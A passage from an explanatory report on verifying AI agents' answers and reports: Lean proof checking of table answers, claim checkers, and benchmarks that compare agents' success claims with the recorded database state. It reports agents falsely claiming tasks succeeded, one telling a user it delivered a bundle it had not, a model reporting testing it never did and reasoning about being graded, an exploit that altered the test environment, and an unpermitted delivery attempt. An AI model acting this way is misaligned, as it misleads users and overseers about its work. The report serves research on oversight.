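5. The model writes a short proof that offers "cleopatra" as the answer and applies the lift to the two facts.
6. The kernel checks the proof. If the proof passes, the system publishes the answer with the label VERIFIED. If it fails, the model sees the error message and can try again, and after a set number of steps the system abstains.

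Longer questions work the same way. One example is how many more executions the Spanish Inquisition's records list for Córdoba than for Valencia, counting both people and effigies. The proof requires four attested values and a checked calculation, (17 + 19) − (2 + 0) = 34, and it fails if the model omits the effigies.

The lift in step 4 is worth writing down even if it looks obvious, because a wrong one can lead to false answers. Suppose the kettle shop adopts the rule that a refund row marked "succeeded" means the customer has the money. That isn't always true of Stripe's refunds, but every proof that used this lift would still pass.

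### What the proof guarantees

Ren proves two theorems about the system. In plain words:

- **No unsupported answers.** If an answer is marked VERIFIED, every table value in its proof came from a tool call that really happened. Everything else the proof assumes comes from a fixed list of definitions, standard Lean axioms and lifts.
- **No invalid steps.** Every step of reasoning in the proof follows from those assumptions.

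Both hold no matter how bad the model is. An outsider can also recheck an answer later with the proof file, the lifts and a copy of Lean, without rerunning the model.

The guarantee depends on several things that the proof doesn't check. The kernel and EG-VAR's own definitions (about 1,000 lines of Lean) must be correct. The tools must read and calculate correctly, the lifts must give the cells their proper meaning, and the source data must be right. (Later sections cover wrong source data and signed evidence.) The guarantee also doesn't cover the translation of the user's question into a formal one, so the system can prove a correct answer to a question the user didn't ask.

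Each lift is an axiom that produces verified evidence, although Ren describes a single rule, which requires an attested value, as the only way to create it. A careless lift can therefore do as much harm as a fault in the base code. There are also many lifts, with 63 for one table of country populations.

EG-VAR grades evidence as verified, supported, plausible or speculative. A proof may lower a grade, for instance because a source is out of date, but no rule raises one. A conclusion can therefore never have a higher grade than its weakest premise:

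$$\text{grade}(\text{conclusion}) \le \min_i \text{grade}(\text{premise}_i)$$

If grades could rise, a system could store a guess, read it back from its own notes and treat it as established. The flight-booking agent did something similar when it wrote an invented confirmation into a calendar. To call a plausible claim verified, the system has to look up the value and build a new proof that doesn't use the guess. Ren also proposes lowering the grade when two sources conflict, but tested EG-VAR only on single tables, so nobody knows how well that would work.

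### Tests with the formal question supplied

Ren first tested EG-VAR with formal questions prepared in advance. The main test used 120 questions, each about a different table from the TableBench benchmark. Two further sets, of 20 questions each, used tables that Ren had altered to contradict what models learn in training. One set had large changes, such as an Italian economy worth $50, and the other had changes of 10 to 25%. The table below gives the number of correct answers. For the altered tables, an answer is correct if it matches the altered values.

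| Setup | Sonnet, original tables (of 120) | Sonnet, large changes (of 20) | Sonnet, small changes (of 20) | Haiku, large changes (of 20) | Haiku, small changes (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table in the prompt, no tools | 107 | 16 | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| All tools | 113 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Tools selected for the table | 114 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| EG-VAR | 120 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

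On the original tables, EG-VAR beat the baseline, which was the same model with the same tools, by six questions. Some of this lead comes from the formal question rather than the proof. One of the six questions was "Which time has the lowest local magnitude?" The baseline gave a time of day, 08:36, which is a reasonable reading, but the expected answer was a date. EG-VAR's formal question already specified that the answer should be a date. In another case, the baseline averaged the wrong rows and reported 6.29 million viewers for a television season instead of 8.45 million, while EG-VAR's formal question specified which rows to use.

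Language models also prepared most of this material. Claude Sonnet drafted the formal questions and the lifts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reviewed them, and Lean rejected any that were badly formed. Ren looked at acceptance rates and recurring faults but didn't edit individual entries. Most questions were simple, and about 88% needed only one piece of evidence.

In one of the altered tables, Egypt has a population of 12 and Yemen about 25 million. When Ren asked which country had more people, Sonnet retrieved both numbers correctly but answered Egypt. It did this in all three runs, even when the question began "According to the table below". EG-VAR answered Yemen, because no proof naming Egypt could pass.

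This weakness appeared in only a narrow range of questions. Haiku followed the table every time it had tools, so the proof checker added nothing to its score. Ren had predicted that Sonnet would override its tools in at least three of five subject areas. With large changes, Sonnet did so only for country populations, so Ren designed the set with small changes. In that set, the problem persisted with tools in only two comparisons, Egypt with Yemen and Madrid with Berlin.

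Sonnet's answer about Egypt was also true. EG-VAR's behaviour is right for a hospital that wants a system to use today's blood test even when the result is surprising. But if the surprising value is a typing error, EG-VAR will prove a false answer.

### When the model translates the question

In ordinary use, nobody prepares a formal question in advance. Ren therefore repeated the main test with the model writing the formal question itself, though the lifts were still ready-made.

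| Outcome | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.2% | 87.5% |
| Proved a different but defensible reading | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Disagreed with a faulty reference answer | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Translation error | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Abstained after the kernel rejected the proof | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Gave up before finishing | 4.2% | 0.0% |

Ren ran Claude Opus 4.7 only on the nine questions that Sonnet had mistranslated or failed to finish. The other 111 results in the Opus column are Sonnet's, so the column doesn't show whether Opus would have made new mistakes on those questions.

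Sonnet's four translation errors were ordinary misreadings. When asked how many hurricanes occurred in September, it required the month cell to equal "September" exactly. The cells held entries like "September 1979", so EG-VAR proved an answer of 9 when the right answer was 19. When asked for the average value of the top five oil and gas companies, Sonnet dropped "top five" and averaged all of the companies. When asked for the average prominence of mountains in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it left out the country.

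The fourth error concerned the difference in total goals between a league's top-scoring forward and its top-scoring midfielder. The right answer is 7, but Sonnet had answered 6 with ordinary tools. When it wrote its own formal question, it used the "league goals" column instead of "total goals" and answered 6 again, this time with a proof.

Of Sonnet's 120 answers, 112 received the VERIFIED label, and 101 of those matched the reference. The other 11 did not match, but a user would see the same label on them. A pipeline had chosen these questions for being unambiguous, yet Ren counts five of the 11 as defensible readings, which shows how hard translation is.

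Some translation errors should be easy to catch. In the Congo case, Sonnet's notes said that it had filtered by country, but the formal question contained no such filter. A simple program could compare the two. Ren has also built, but not tested, a version in which three models translate the question independently and the system checks whether they agree. This would probably catch careless slips but not a misreading that all three models share. Another safeguard would be to turn the formal question back into plain words and show it to the user, who could see at once that "top five" had disappeared. (Translating a company's policies into rules raises the same difficulty.)

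### What the guarantee costs

On the same 120 questions, Sonnet with tools and no proof checker gave 114 correct answers. When it also had to translate the question and prove the answer, it gave 101. That total would rise to 108 if the defensible readings and the answers marked wrong against faulty reference answers were counted as correct. The remaining 12 are the four translation errors and eight questions with no answer.

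EG-VAR didn't clearly reduce wrong answers either. Ordinary tool use produced six answers that didn't match the reference, while EG-VAR produced 11, four of which Ren counts as plain errors. For everyday questions about trustworthy tables, the proof checker mainly reduced the number of answers. It helped when the table contradicted the model's memory. When Sonnet translated the questions about tables with large changes, EG-VAR followed the table in all 20 cases, compared with 16 for ordinary tool use.

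A wrong answer also becomes easier to investigate. An auditor who doubts the hurricane count can read the formal question, find the exact match on "September", and correct it. An ordinary answer of 9 would not show what caused the error.

EG-VAR also can't answer a question when a lift it needs is missing. In one case, the formal question needed a sum over the top few rows, and EG-VAR abstained because nobody had written a lift for that calculation on that table. The baseline used a related calculation and happened to give the expected answer. Abstaining was right given the rules, but the user got no answer. Writing lifts makes more sense for an organization that asks thousands of questions about a few stable tables, since each lift can be reused, but the work is hard to justify for a table that somebody consults once.

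### Checking claims against a knowledge base

A system can also let the model write its answer freely and look up each claim before releasing it. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, built a checker that does this with a *knowledge graph*, a database of three-part facts such as (Colorado River, length, 2,334,000 metres). A program extracts claims of the same form from the model's answer. The checker looks for each one in the graph and applies seven rules, one of which is that a river's source must be higher than its mouth. If any claim is missing from the graph or breaks a rule, the user sees "I don't know".

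The system answered 89.1% of questions about rivers in the United States correctly, compared with 89.5% for a system that retrieved passages and answered without any check. Ackermann and Emanuilov report no false answers when the graph lacked support and no errors among the answers it did support, so the remaining tenth were apparently refusals. If that is right, the checker turned wrong answers into refusals while losing almost no correct ones, a better tradeoff than EG-VAR's.

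The evidence for this is weak, however. Each test ran once, and the evaluation assumed that the program extracted every claim perfectly, so the hardest part of the design remains untested. The checker rejected only half of the claims that broke its rules. A language model had filled in about 15% of the graph's attributes, so the graph may contain some of the invented facts it is meant to catch. The reported perfect score for appropriate refusals also means little, because the system refuses when a claim isn't in the graph, and the evaluation counts any such refusal as appropriate.

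The checker also doesn't compare the answer to the question, so a model asked where a river ends could reply with where it begins and pass.

In the follow-up *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) use these results to argue that language models inevitably invent facts because of how they work. They are responding to OpenAI researchers who blame tests that reward guessing. But the success of an outside check doesn't show that better training would fail. Ackermann and Emanuilov also trained one small model to say "I don't know", and only 56.7% of its refusals were appropriate, which is weak evidence about much larger models.

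### Keeping the part of an answer that passes

The Licensing Oracle withholds a whole answer if one claim fails. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, proposes keeping as much of the answer as possible. A model splits the answer into claims, each with a weight for its importance. Another model scores how strongly the retrieved documents support and contradict each claim. The system then considers every set of claims $S$ that satisfies all of its rules, and keeps the one with the greatest total weight:

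$$\max_{S} \sum_{c \in S} w(c)$$

Koomullil illustrates this with an invented clinical answer that makes five claims. Under the example's rules, every claim must have support, and the system may recommend the drug only if the documents support the conclusion that the patient has no relevant allergy.

| Claim | Weight | Documents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 3.0 | Support it | Kept |
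| Recommended drug | 2.0 | Support it | Dropped, because the allergy claim failed |
| How often to take it | 1.0 | Support it | Kept |
| Allergy check found no problem | 1.5 | Contradict it | Dropped |
| Follow-up schedule | 0.5 | Say too little | Dropped |

The patient's doctor receives claims worth 4.0 out of 8.0. A system that refused the whole answer would have withheld the diagnosis, and one that checked only for contradictions would have recommended a drug to a patient who may be allergic to it.

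Koomullil presents this as the desired result, but the remaining answer gives a dose frequency without naming a drug. A rule requiring a drug name with every dose would fix the problem, but someone has to think of adding it. The doctor may also most need to know that the documents contradict the allergy check. The design logs dropped claims, which helps an auditor more than a doctor who sees only the two remaining claims.

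Much of the design exists as Lean code, including the definition of the partial answer and proofs of its basic properties, such as that adding a rule can never increase the total weight. The summary card meant to accompany each answer exists only as a specification. Koomullil ran four pilot tests, which covered the contradiction check, the stability of text comparisons under rewording, and the control of agents' actions. None tested partial answers.

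In its pilot, the contradiction check caught every contradiction that Koomullil had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A simpler comparison of text similarity had to block at least 26.6% of them to catch every contradiction. But the proof behind the contradiction check covers less than an EG-VAR proof does. It shows that the program applies its thresholds correctly to the model's scores for support and contradiction, but those scores may be wrong.

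### Who wrote the condition

A strict check is only as useful as the condition it tests, so it matters where that condition comes from. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) uses this to rate verification methods on a scale from L0 to L5. At L0, the model under test declares the condition itself. At L1, the condition is a fixed rule taken from the problem's text, and at L2 it comes from an independent source, such as a measurement or a known correct answer. A second language model doesn't count as independent, because it may make the same mistakes.

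The scale is a single author's conceptual proposal. Language models that applied it without seeing Yin's answers agreed with one another fairly well but only moderately with Yin, and no independent people have tried it yet. Still, it is useful to ask who wrote the condition, because an answer can be called "verified" even if a model wrote the condition it was checked against. Yin discusses an earlier system in which Lean checks proofs of statements that a model wrote. The proof checking belongs near the top of the scale and the statements at the bottom. The same is true of EG-VAR's proof checking and its formal statements when the model translates the question. Even Ren's prepared questions lacked an independent author by this standard, since one model wrote them and another reviewed them.

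Yin's own mathematics agent split each problem into parts and used a conventional program to check the solutions. The program passed all 42 of its own tests. Yet over three runs the agent solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems, while the same model working alone solved all 20 each time. The model often split the problems badly, so the program checked the wrong parts. The checks could not have improved on the model's perfect score, but they could have left it unchanged.

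### Whether anything is missing

Suppose the task is to find every number $x$ for which $x^2 = 2x$. If a model proposes only 2, a checker substitutes it, gets 4 = 4 and passes the answer, even though 0 is also a solution. Yin's agent made this kind of mistake when it returned only 2 for a problem whose answers were 0 and 2, and the answer passed the substitution check.

The example separates two guarantees. Let $C$ be the set of proposed answers and $P$ the condition they should satisfy. *Correctness* means that every proposed answer satisfies the condition, and *completeness* means that the proposal includes every answer that does:

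$$\text{correctness: } \forall c \in C,\ P(c) \qquad\qquad \text{completeness: } \forall x,\ P(x) \Rightarrow x \in C$$

More substitution would never have found the 0, because nobody had proposed it. A program that solves the equation and compares all the solutions with the proposed ones finds it immediately. Yin's scale defines L3 as this kind of completeness for a single property, L4 as completeness for a whole field, and L5 as completeness for every possible question, which is impossible. Completeness requires a procedure that is certain to find every answer. Yin argues that questions about the open world, such as what is wrong with a patient, have no such procedure, so the best available result is a well-supported answer.

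A table falls between these cases. EG-VAR's tool reads every row, so its proof shows that no crater in the table is larger than Cleopatra, but not that the table lists every crater. The database query that returned the first 100 of 343 accounts is harder to handle, because a lift that treats the returned rows as the whole result would let the system prove that there are only 100 accounts. A sound lift would require the database to confirm that it had returned every matching row.

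The Licensing Oracle checks claims one at a time. If a river has five tributaries and the model names three, each claim passes and the user receives a list that looks complete. Koomullil's partial answers omit claims by design, so a doctor who reads one needs to see the omitted claims beside it.

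## Comparing an agent's report with the recorded state

A program can prove what a table contains. An agent that has just changed the table also claims that it did what the user asked, and anyone with access can test that claim by looking at the table. If the shop's agent writes "Your refund has been issued", the shop can look for the refund row.

### Scoring the result instead of the message

Two benchmarks do this automatically. The first, τ²-bench, is the successor to the customer-service test by Yao and colleagues. An agent talks to a simulated customer about flights, shop orders or phone service, and uses tools to look things up and change them. When the conversation ends, a program examines the final state. In retail it compares the database with the expected one. In telecom, as Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, explain, it tests conditions such as whether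 the customer's phone reaches a required data speed. For 20 of the 114 telecom tasks, the agent must also have handed the customer over to a person. (The benchmark returns in a later section as a test of gates.)

The second, AppWorld, gives an agent tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping, then runs tests on the data the agent leaves behind. Neither benchmark gives an agent credit for saying it has finished.

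This scoring makes it possible to sort every attempt by what the agent said and what it achieved:

| | Recorded state is right | Recorded state is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent claims success | Correct claim | False success |
| Agent admits failure | Underclaim | Honest failure |

Researchers report false success claims as a share of failed attempts, of all attempts, or of all success claims, and these figures can differ severalfold for the same agent. The third is the relevant one for a customer who reads "all done".

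The final state should take precedence over the transcript because the agent writes much of the transcript. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies this rule when it writes programs to check agent tasks. The programs compare the database before and after the task wherever that can settle a requirement, and use the transcript only for what the database can't show, such as whether the agent asked the customer to confirm before issuing a refund.

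A score based only on the final state misses procedural violations. Cao, Driouich and Thomas, whose work Advani summarises, found them in 27 to 78% of the runs that the original τ-bench counted as successes. The agent must also be unable to tamper with the checking program. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three coding and command-line benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the agent's work could alter the environment in which the official tests ran.

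### How often agents claim success falsely

Advani sorted 9,876 τ²-bench conversations from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

| Domain | Attempts | Failed | False success, share of failed | Honest failure, share of failed | Unclear, share of failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
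| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

Most attempts succeeded, so false claims of success occurred in about 10% of all airline and retail conversations. If every successful retail conversation also ended with a claim of success, about 12% of the success claims that retail customers read were false. GPT-5.2 made false claims in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but its reasoning tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

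The telecom figure stands out, perhaps because the simulated customer also operates the phone and can see whether it works, while in the airline and retail tasks only the agent can change the records. An agent can't easily keep up a false claim when the customer can answer "I still have no signal." Advani offers this as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only such domain and has just 15 false successes. Telecom tasks also differ from refunds in other ways.

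Advani's labels come from the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" count as a claim of success, and those such as "I cannot" count as an admission of failure. A message with both or neither is labeled unclear. People who read 200 of the failed conversations agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time. The unclear cases can't explain the telecom result, because even if all of them were false successes, the share would rise only to 21%.

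A remaining weakness is that the label combines a phrase in the message with a failing score, without checking the particular action the message describes. Suppose a customer asks for a refund and a change of address, and the agent issues the refund and reports it but forgets the address. This could be labelled false success, although what the agent said was true and the fault was an omission.

AppWorld's agents write "success" or "fail" into a status field, which avoids the problem of wording. They wrote "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed attempts that had a status. The figure comes from four older model families, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all from 2024 or earlier. It covers only the two agent designs that ever wrote "fail", and it excludes agents that stopped without writing a status.

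Newer models still do it, at least with robots. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote code to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, attempting each task three times. The agent ended each attempt by stating whether it had succeeded, and a hidden program checked the objects in the simulation.

| Agent | Failed attempts (of 75) | Admitted failure | Claimed success | Made no claim | False share of all success claims |
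|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, in Codex | 20 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 3 of 57 (5%) |
| Claude Opus 5, in the benchmark's own software | 38 | 14 | 13 | 11 | 13 of 49 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 5, in Claude Code | 41 | 12 | 11 | 18 | 11 of 41 (27%) |

The attempts without a claim all ran out of tool calls or time. Among failed attempts in which the agents made a claim, Astra was wrong in 3 of 17 and Opus in about half. The samples are small, each task used one fixed scene, and the two models ran in different software. Still, the robot had failed in about a quarter of the attempts that Opus reported as successes.

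### Why reading the transcript is not enough

A company that can't write a checking program for every task may use an LLM judge to assess from each conversation whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 295 conversations.

The results use *AUROC*, which works like Kumaran's test of stated confidence. Here it is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half.

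A perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.64 under any of five sets of instructions. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's closing message, and 0.63 when he gave it the full task specification, which the agent never had.

The judges seem to have taken confident language as evidence. They rated conversations that ended in a claim of success as much more likely to be complete than those that ended in an admission of failure, whatever had happened. It is reasonable to believe an admission, which is good evidence of failure, but the judges were wrong to give a claim of success similar weight.

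AppWorld's agents write no closing message, and the judges there saw only a list of the agent's calls to the apps. The best score was 0.54. Advani found that judges took long lists of calls as a sign of success. Telling the judges that an agent can't complete a change by only reading data raised GPT-4o's score from 0.39 to 0.54 but lowered Sonnet 4.5's.

These judges are now old, and a current model might do better. But none of them had access to the final database. A judge that is given only the transcript also bases its verdict partly on any false receipt in it.

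A simple statistical model that counts words and word pairs scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, so the transcripts did contain useful clues. If a company has people review the 10% of conversations that this detector finds most suspicious, they will find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. Half of the flagged conversations will be false alarms. The detector learns the vocabulary of its subject, so its score falls to between 0.66 and 0.70 when it is trained on airline conversations and used on retail ones, or the reverse. Both the detector and the judges also changed their verdict in about 20 to 25% of cases when Advani rewrote honest admissions in a confident style.

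### Reports made before the task is finished

Many agents report on their work, and the surrounding software may use the report to decide whether to continue. In a survey of 17 agent frameworks, Wang and colleagues found that 13 normally base this decision on a signal from the model. In one telecom run, a phone's data speed was 27.5 megabits per second, but the task required at least 200. The model reported that the task was done, and the software stopped.

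To measure such reports, Wang and colleagues told agents in τ²-bench to end each message to the customer with a tag for the current stage. The four tags mean that the agent still needs information, is ready to act, has changed something but not finished, or has completed the task.

The right tag comes from the recorded state. A program starts a fresh copy of the simulated world and replays the conversation up to the message in question. If $s_0$ is the state at the start and $s$ is the state after the replay, the stage is

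$$\text{stage}(s) = \begin{cases} \text{completed} & \text{if } s \text{ meets the task's goal} \\ \text{under way} & \text{if } s \neq s_0 \text{ and the goal is not met} \\ \text{before acting} & \text{if } s = s_0 \text{ and the goal is not met} \end{cases}$$

The database can't show whether an agent that has changed nothing still needs information, so either of the first two tags counts as correct until the agent acts. The program works out the stage before anyone looks at the agent's tag, but an audit found that an early version of the rule ignored the required handover in the 20 telecom tasks that end with one, and marked those tasks as complete from the first message.

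The table shows how often the tags were right in telecom tasks.

| Model | Before acting | Under way | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ignoring formatting | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ignoring formatting | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.5, which ran with reasoning turned off, was almost always right at the start of a task and usually right at the end, but nearly nine in ten of its reports in between were wrong. In the models that were weakest mid-task, 82 to 90% of the wrong tags named a stage the agent had already left. An outdated tag is safer than a premature claim of completion, but it can still do harm. For example, software that reads "ready to act" after a refund has gone through might prompt the agent to issue it again.

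GPT-6 Astra had the opposite pattern. All 726 of its mid-task reports were correct, but fewer than half of its reports after completion were, and every wrong tag named an earlier stage. Of its 70 errors after completion, 18 came after it had handed the customer to a person, and 42 came before the customer said the problem was gone. Waiting for the customer to confirm the repair is a reasonable standard for "completed", although it differs from the benchmark's definition. Wang and colleagues caution that they identified the customer's confirmation by keyword search, and that the pattern doesn't prove the model was being careful.

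The phrase "ignoring formatting" matters because Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, a data format, and the original parser rejected all of its tags. Under that parser, Astra scored 0% at every stage, and software using the same parser would have received no usable report.

Wang and colleagues also wrote 12 scripted tasks in which they could place a report wherever they wanted. In most mid-task failures on these tasks, the agent gave no report or made a tool call where a report should have been. Telling the model the correct stage closed little of the gap. In another test, they took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to a different system. The task was just as incomplete as before, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. The agents seem to have reported that their own part was over, which a customer would easily misread as the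 whole task being finished.

Where software can derive the stage from the database, it has little reason to rely on the agent's tag.

### Measuring before claiming

*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tests whether a rule about when an agent may claim success makes its claims more reliable. Four models designed simple mechanical parts, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes, by writing code for a computer-aided design (CAD) program. The program can measure the finished shape exactly, and the 13 tasks come with 122 checks on dimensions, holes and volume. In each condition, every model tried every task three times, for a total of 156 attempts.

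A *silent failure* occurs when the code produces a valid solid, the agent says it is done, and the part fails at least one check. A crash doesn't count, because the user would notice it.

In the simplest setup, the model writes the code once and reports. In the second, it works in a loop in which the software builds each version and returns measurements, including the overall size, the volume, and the radius and length of every hole. The software never returns the target values or a verdict, so the model has to compare the measurements with the request. If the model submits new code and reports "done" at the same time, the software doesn't accept the claim until the model has received measurements of what that code builds.

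Rodrigues and colleagues then removed only this last rule, and ran the loop again with the same measurements available.

| | One attempt, no measurements | Measurements, no rule | Measurements required before claiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent failures (of 156) | 22 | 14 | 5 |
| Success claims that were correct | 64.1% | 67.6% | 96.0% |
| Correct parts | 64.1% | 64.1% | 77.6% |

They credit the improvement to the rule, not the measurements. The second and third rows of the table support this, since providing measurements without the rule barely changed the share of correct claims and did not change the share of correct parts. The evidence on silent failures is weaker. They fell from 22 to 14 without the rule, which is about half of the total fall to 5, and the further fall from 14 to 5 narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.056). One of the four models had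 two silent failures with the rule and none without it. For two models, the runs without the rule also took place three months later than the runs with it.

The rule ensures that the model receives the measurements but can't make it act on them. DeepSeek-V3.2 designed a bushing with a central hole that stopped at 15 mm instead of running the full 30 mm. The measurements showed the error, and the model's final reply described the hole as half the required length but still ended with "done".

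In a third setup, the same model also acted as a separate checker that decided when to claim success. This setup had 4 silent failures, but it claimed success in only 57% of attempts, compared with 81% under the rule, and withheld 11 correct parts.

Rodrigues and colleagues also audited their own grader, and an engineering review showed that some checks were too loose. One 8 mm thick plate had passed with holes only 5 mm deep, although they should have gone all the way through. After tightening the checks, they regraded 519 stored attempts. Eighteen changed from pass to fail, and none changed from fail to pass. Seventeen of the 18 were silent failures.

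An engineer on the team then judged 81 parts without seeing the grades, and disagreed with 14. Ten of these disagreements concerned one bracket, whose written description allows two readings of its depth. In three of the other four, the grader had counted the part as a silent failure but the engineer considered it correct. Accepting the engineer's view of those three changes the main result from 22 against 5 to 20 against 4. Leaving out the bracket changes it to 16 against 2, out of 144 attempts each. The difference remains under both corrections, but the exact rates depend on 13 tasks, two of which produced most of the silent failures.

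### A checker that reads the saved result

Most office work doesn't come with a ready set of checks. In *StateAct*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) tried a more general method for agents that use a desktop computer. When the main agent says it has finished, a fresh model receives the original task and access to the machine. It can read files, databases and web pages but can't use the file editor. It never sees the main agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping, so they can't influence its judgement. If it finds a fault, the main agent is sent back to fix it, up to three times.

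In one task, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The downloads folder contained a file with all 14, but the calendar had only 8, so the checker rejected the work. A judge reading the transcript might well have accepted the file as proof that the import had succeeded.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long desktop tasks, using Claude Opus 4.8. The checker wrongly rejected only one of the 29 fully correct results, but it passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. Only 14 of those 68 had faults that inspecting the files could have revealed, such as work saved in the wrong place. Most of the others had wrong values or reflected misread instructions. The checker used the same sources as the agent and tended to read them the same way, so it reached the same wrong answer.

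The count of 68 covers only final results. It leaves out faults that the agent corrected after a rejection, so it slightly understates how well the checker works. In one such case, the checker worked out the status of 40 sales leads from the original records and found one that came from an outdated entry. The agent corrected it and the task succeeded. With the checker turned off, the share of fully correct tasks fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, a difference of about four tasks.

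Access to the recorded state therefore solves only part of the problem, because a checker also needs a correct value to compare it with. The CAD grader could detect a wrong dimension because someone had already written down the right one, but Yang and colleagues' checker had to determine the right value itself.

### Whether training rewards honest reports

Developers often train agents on tasks like those in τ²-bench, using a program that rewards the right final state regardless of what the agent says. This is useful in a test because a confident message can't raise the score, but in training it means the agent gets no reward for telling the truth along the way.

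*EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that write training tasks for other models. Its comparison system, a standard coding agent, wrote a task that required a model to deliver audio clips by an approved route. In two recorded attempts, the model tried a route without permission and the tool rejected the delivery. In one attempt, the model apologised for the error. In the other, it told the user that it had "prepared and delivered the bundle". In both, the model later got permission, delivered the clips properly and received full reward. The grading program checked the clips, the approved delivery receipt and the final state, but not the model's messages.

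The training method, called GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets a score relative to the group,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)},$$

and training makes the text of attempts with positive scores more likely. The honest and the false attempt have the same reward, so they have the same $A_i$. If other attempts in the group fail, both scores are positive and training reinforces the false sentence along with the successful delivery. If every attempt gets full reward, as happened in the recorded groups for this task, there is no difference to learn from, and training neither encourages nor discourages the lie.

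This case shows a missing incentive, which developers could supply. A single case doesn't establish that such training makes models dishonest. The replay method of Wang and colleagues gives the state at the moment of each message, so a training program could check a claim of "delivered" against that state and lower the reward if nothing had arrived. The program would have to penalise false claims without making silence the safest choice.

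### What developers measure

Model developers can also test whether their models report honestly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes separate tests for honest summaries of code, uncritical reporting of flawed results, lazy investigation and overconfidence. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's commentary on the card, puts the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6.

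That would be a large improvement, but the card also describes lapses by the model during Anthropic's own use. It reported a production release as healthy without enough checking, and in another case reported end-to-end testing that it hadn't done. Anthropic also found that the model often reasons about being graded, sometimes without mentioning this in its visible reasoning. A model that recognises a test may report more carefully there than at work, so a low rate in testing is weaker evidence of a low rate in ordinary use.

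An agent can also mislead people without stating anything false. Suppose it has to total twelve monthly sales files and can't find the one for March. It adds up the other eleven, saves the total and writes, "I've saved the sales total." A check that only looks for a saved total will pass. But the transcript contains the error from the failed attempt to open the March file. A program could list such errors and require the agent's final message to account for each one.

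## Writing rules for permitted state changes

Comparing an agent's report with the database can reveal a wrong refund, but only after the shop has paid it. To prevent wrong refunds, the shop needs rules for which proposed actions may run. The policy usually already exists as a document for human staff, so someone has to turn its sentences into preconditions that a program can check.

### What a rule has to see

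A program can check some rules using only the *arguments* of the proposed action, which are the values the model filled in. To enforce "at most five passengers per reservation", it counts the names in the booking call. For other rules, the program must read the *current database*. For example, whether an airline customer may change flights depends on the ticket class stored for the reservation. A rule can also depend on the *sequence of earlier actions*, such as whether the agent identified the customer before opening an order, or on the *conversation*, such as whether the customer said "yes" to the details.

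In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) sorted the airline policy of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench in a similar way. They found 43 requirements and judged that 29 can't be checked from the arguments alone.

| What the check needs | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments only | 14 | A booking uses at most one travel certificate, one credit card and three gift cards |
| An earlier lookup | 10 | The payment method is already in the customer's profile |
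| The conversation | 15 | The customer says "yes" after the agent lists the details |
| Both a lookup and the conversation | 4 | The customer's insurance covers the reason for cancelling |

A gate that can query the database itself could also check the ten requirements that need a lookup. It could then check 24 of the 43 requirements, and the remaining 19 would still depend on what somebody said.

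The count is debatable. Kang and colleagues name three borderline cases that would lower it from 29 to 26. On the other hand, they classify "must not change the origin or destination" as an arguments-only rule, although a program needs the original booking to check it.

They also prove that better reasoning can't replace the missing information. An agent might make the same booking call after a clear "yes" or after no answer at all. A check that sees only the call has to give the same verdict both times, so one verdict will be wrong. Let $p(H, A)$ be the probability that call $A$ complies with the policy, given the history $H$. The best score a check can assign from $A$ alone is the average of $p$ over the possible histories, and the extra squared error from ignoring the history is

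$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(p(H,A) \mid A)\big].$$

If half of all identical booking calls follow a real "yes", $p$ is 1 for those calls and 0 for the rest. The best available score is then 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, and the extra error is 0.25.

### One refund rule in full

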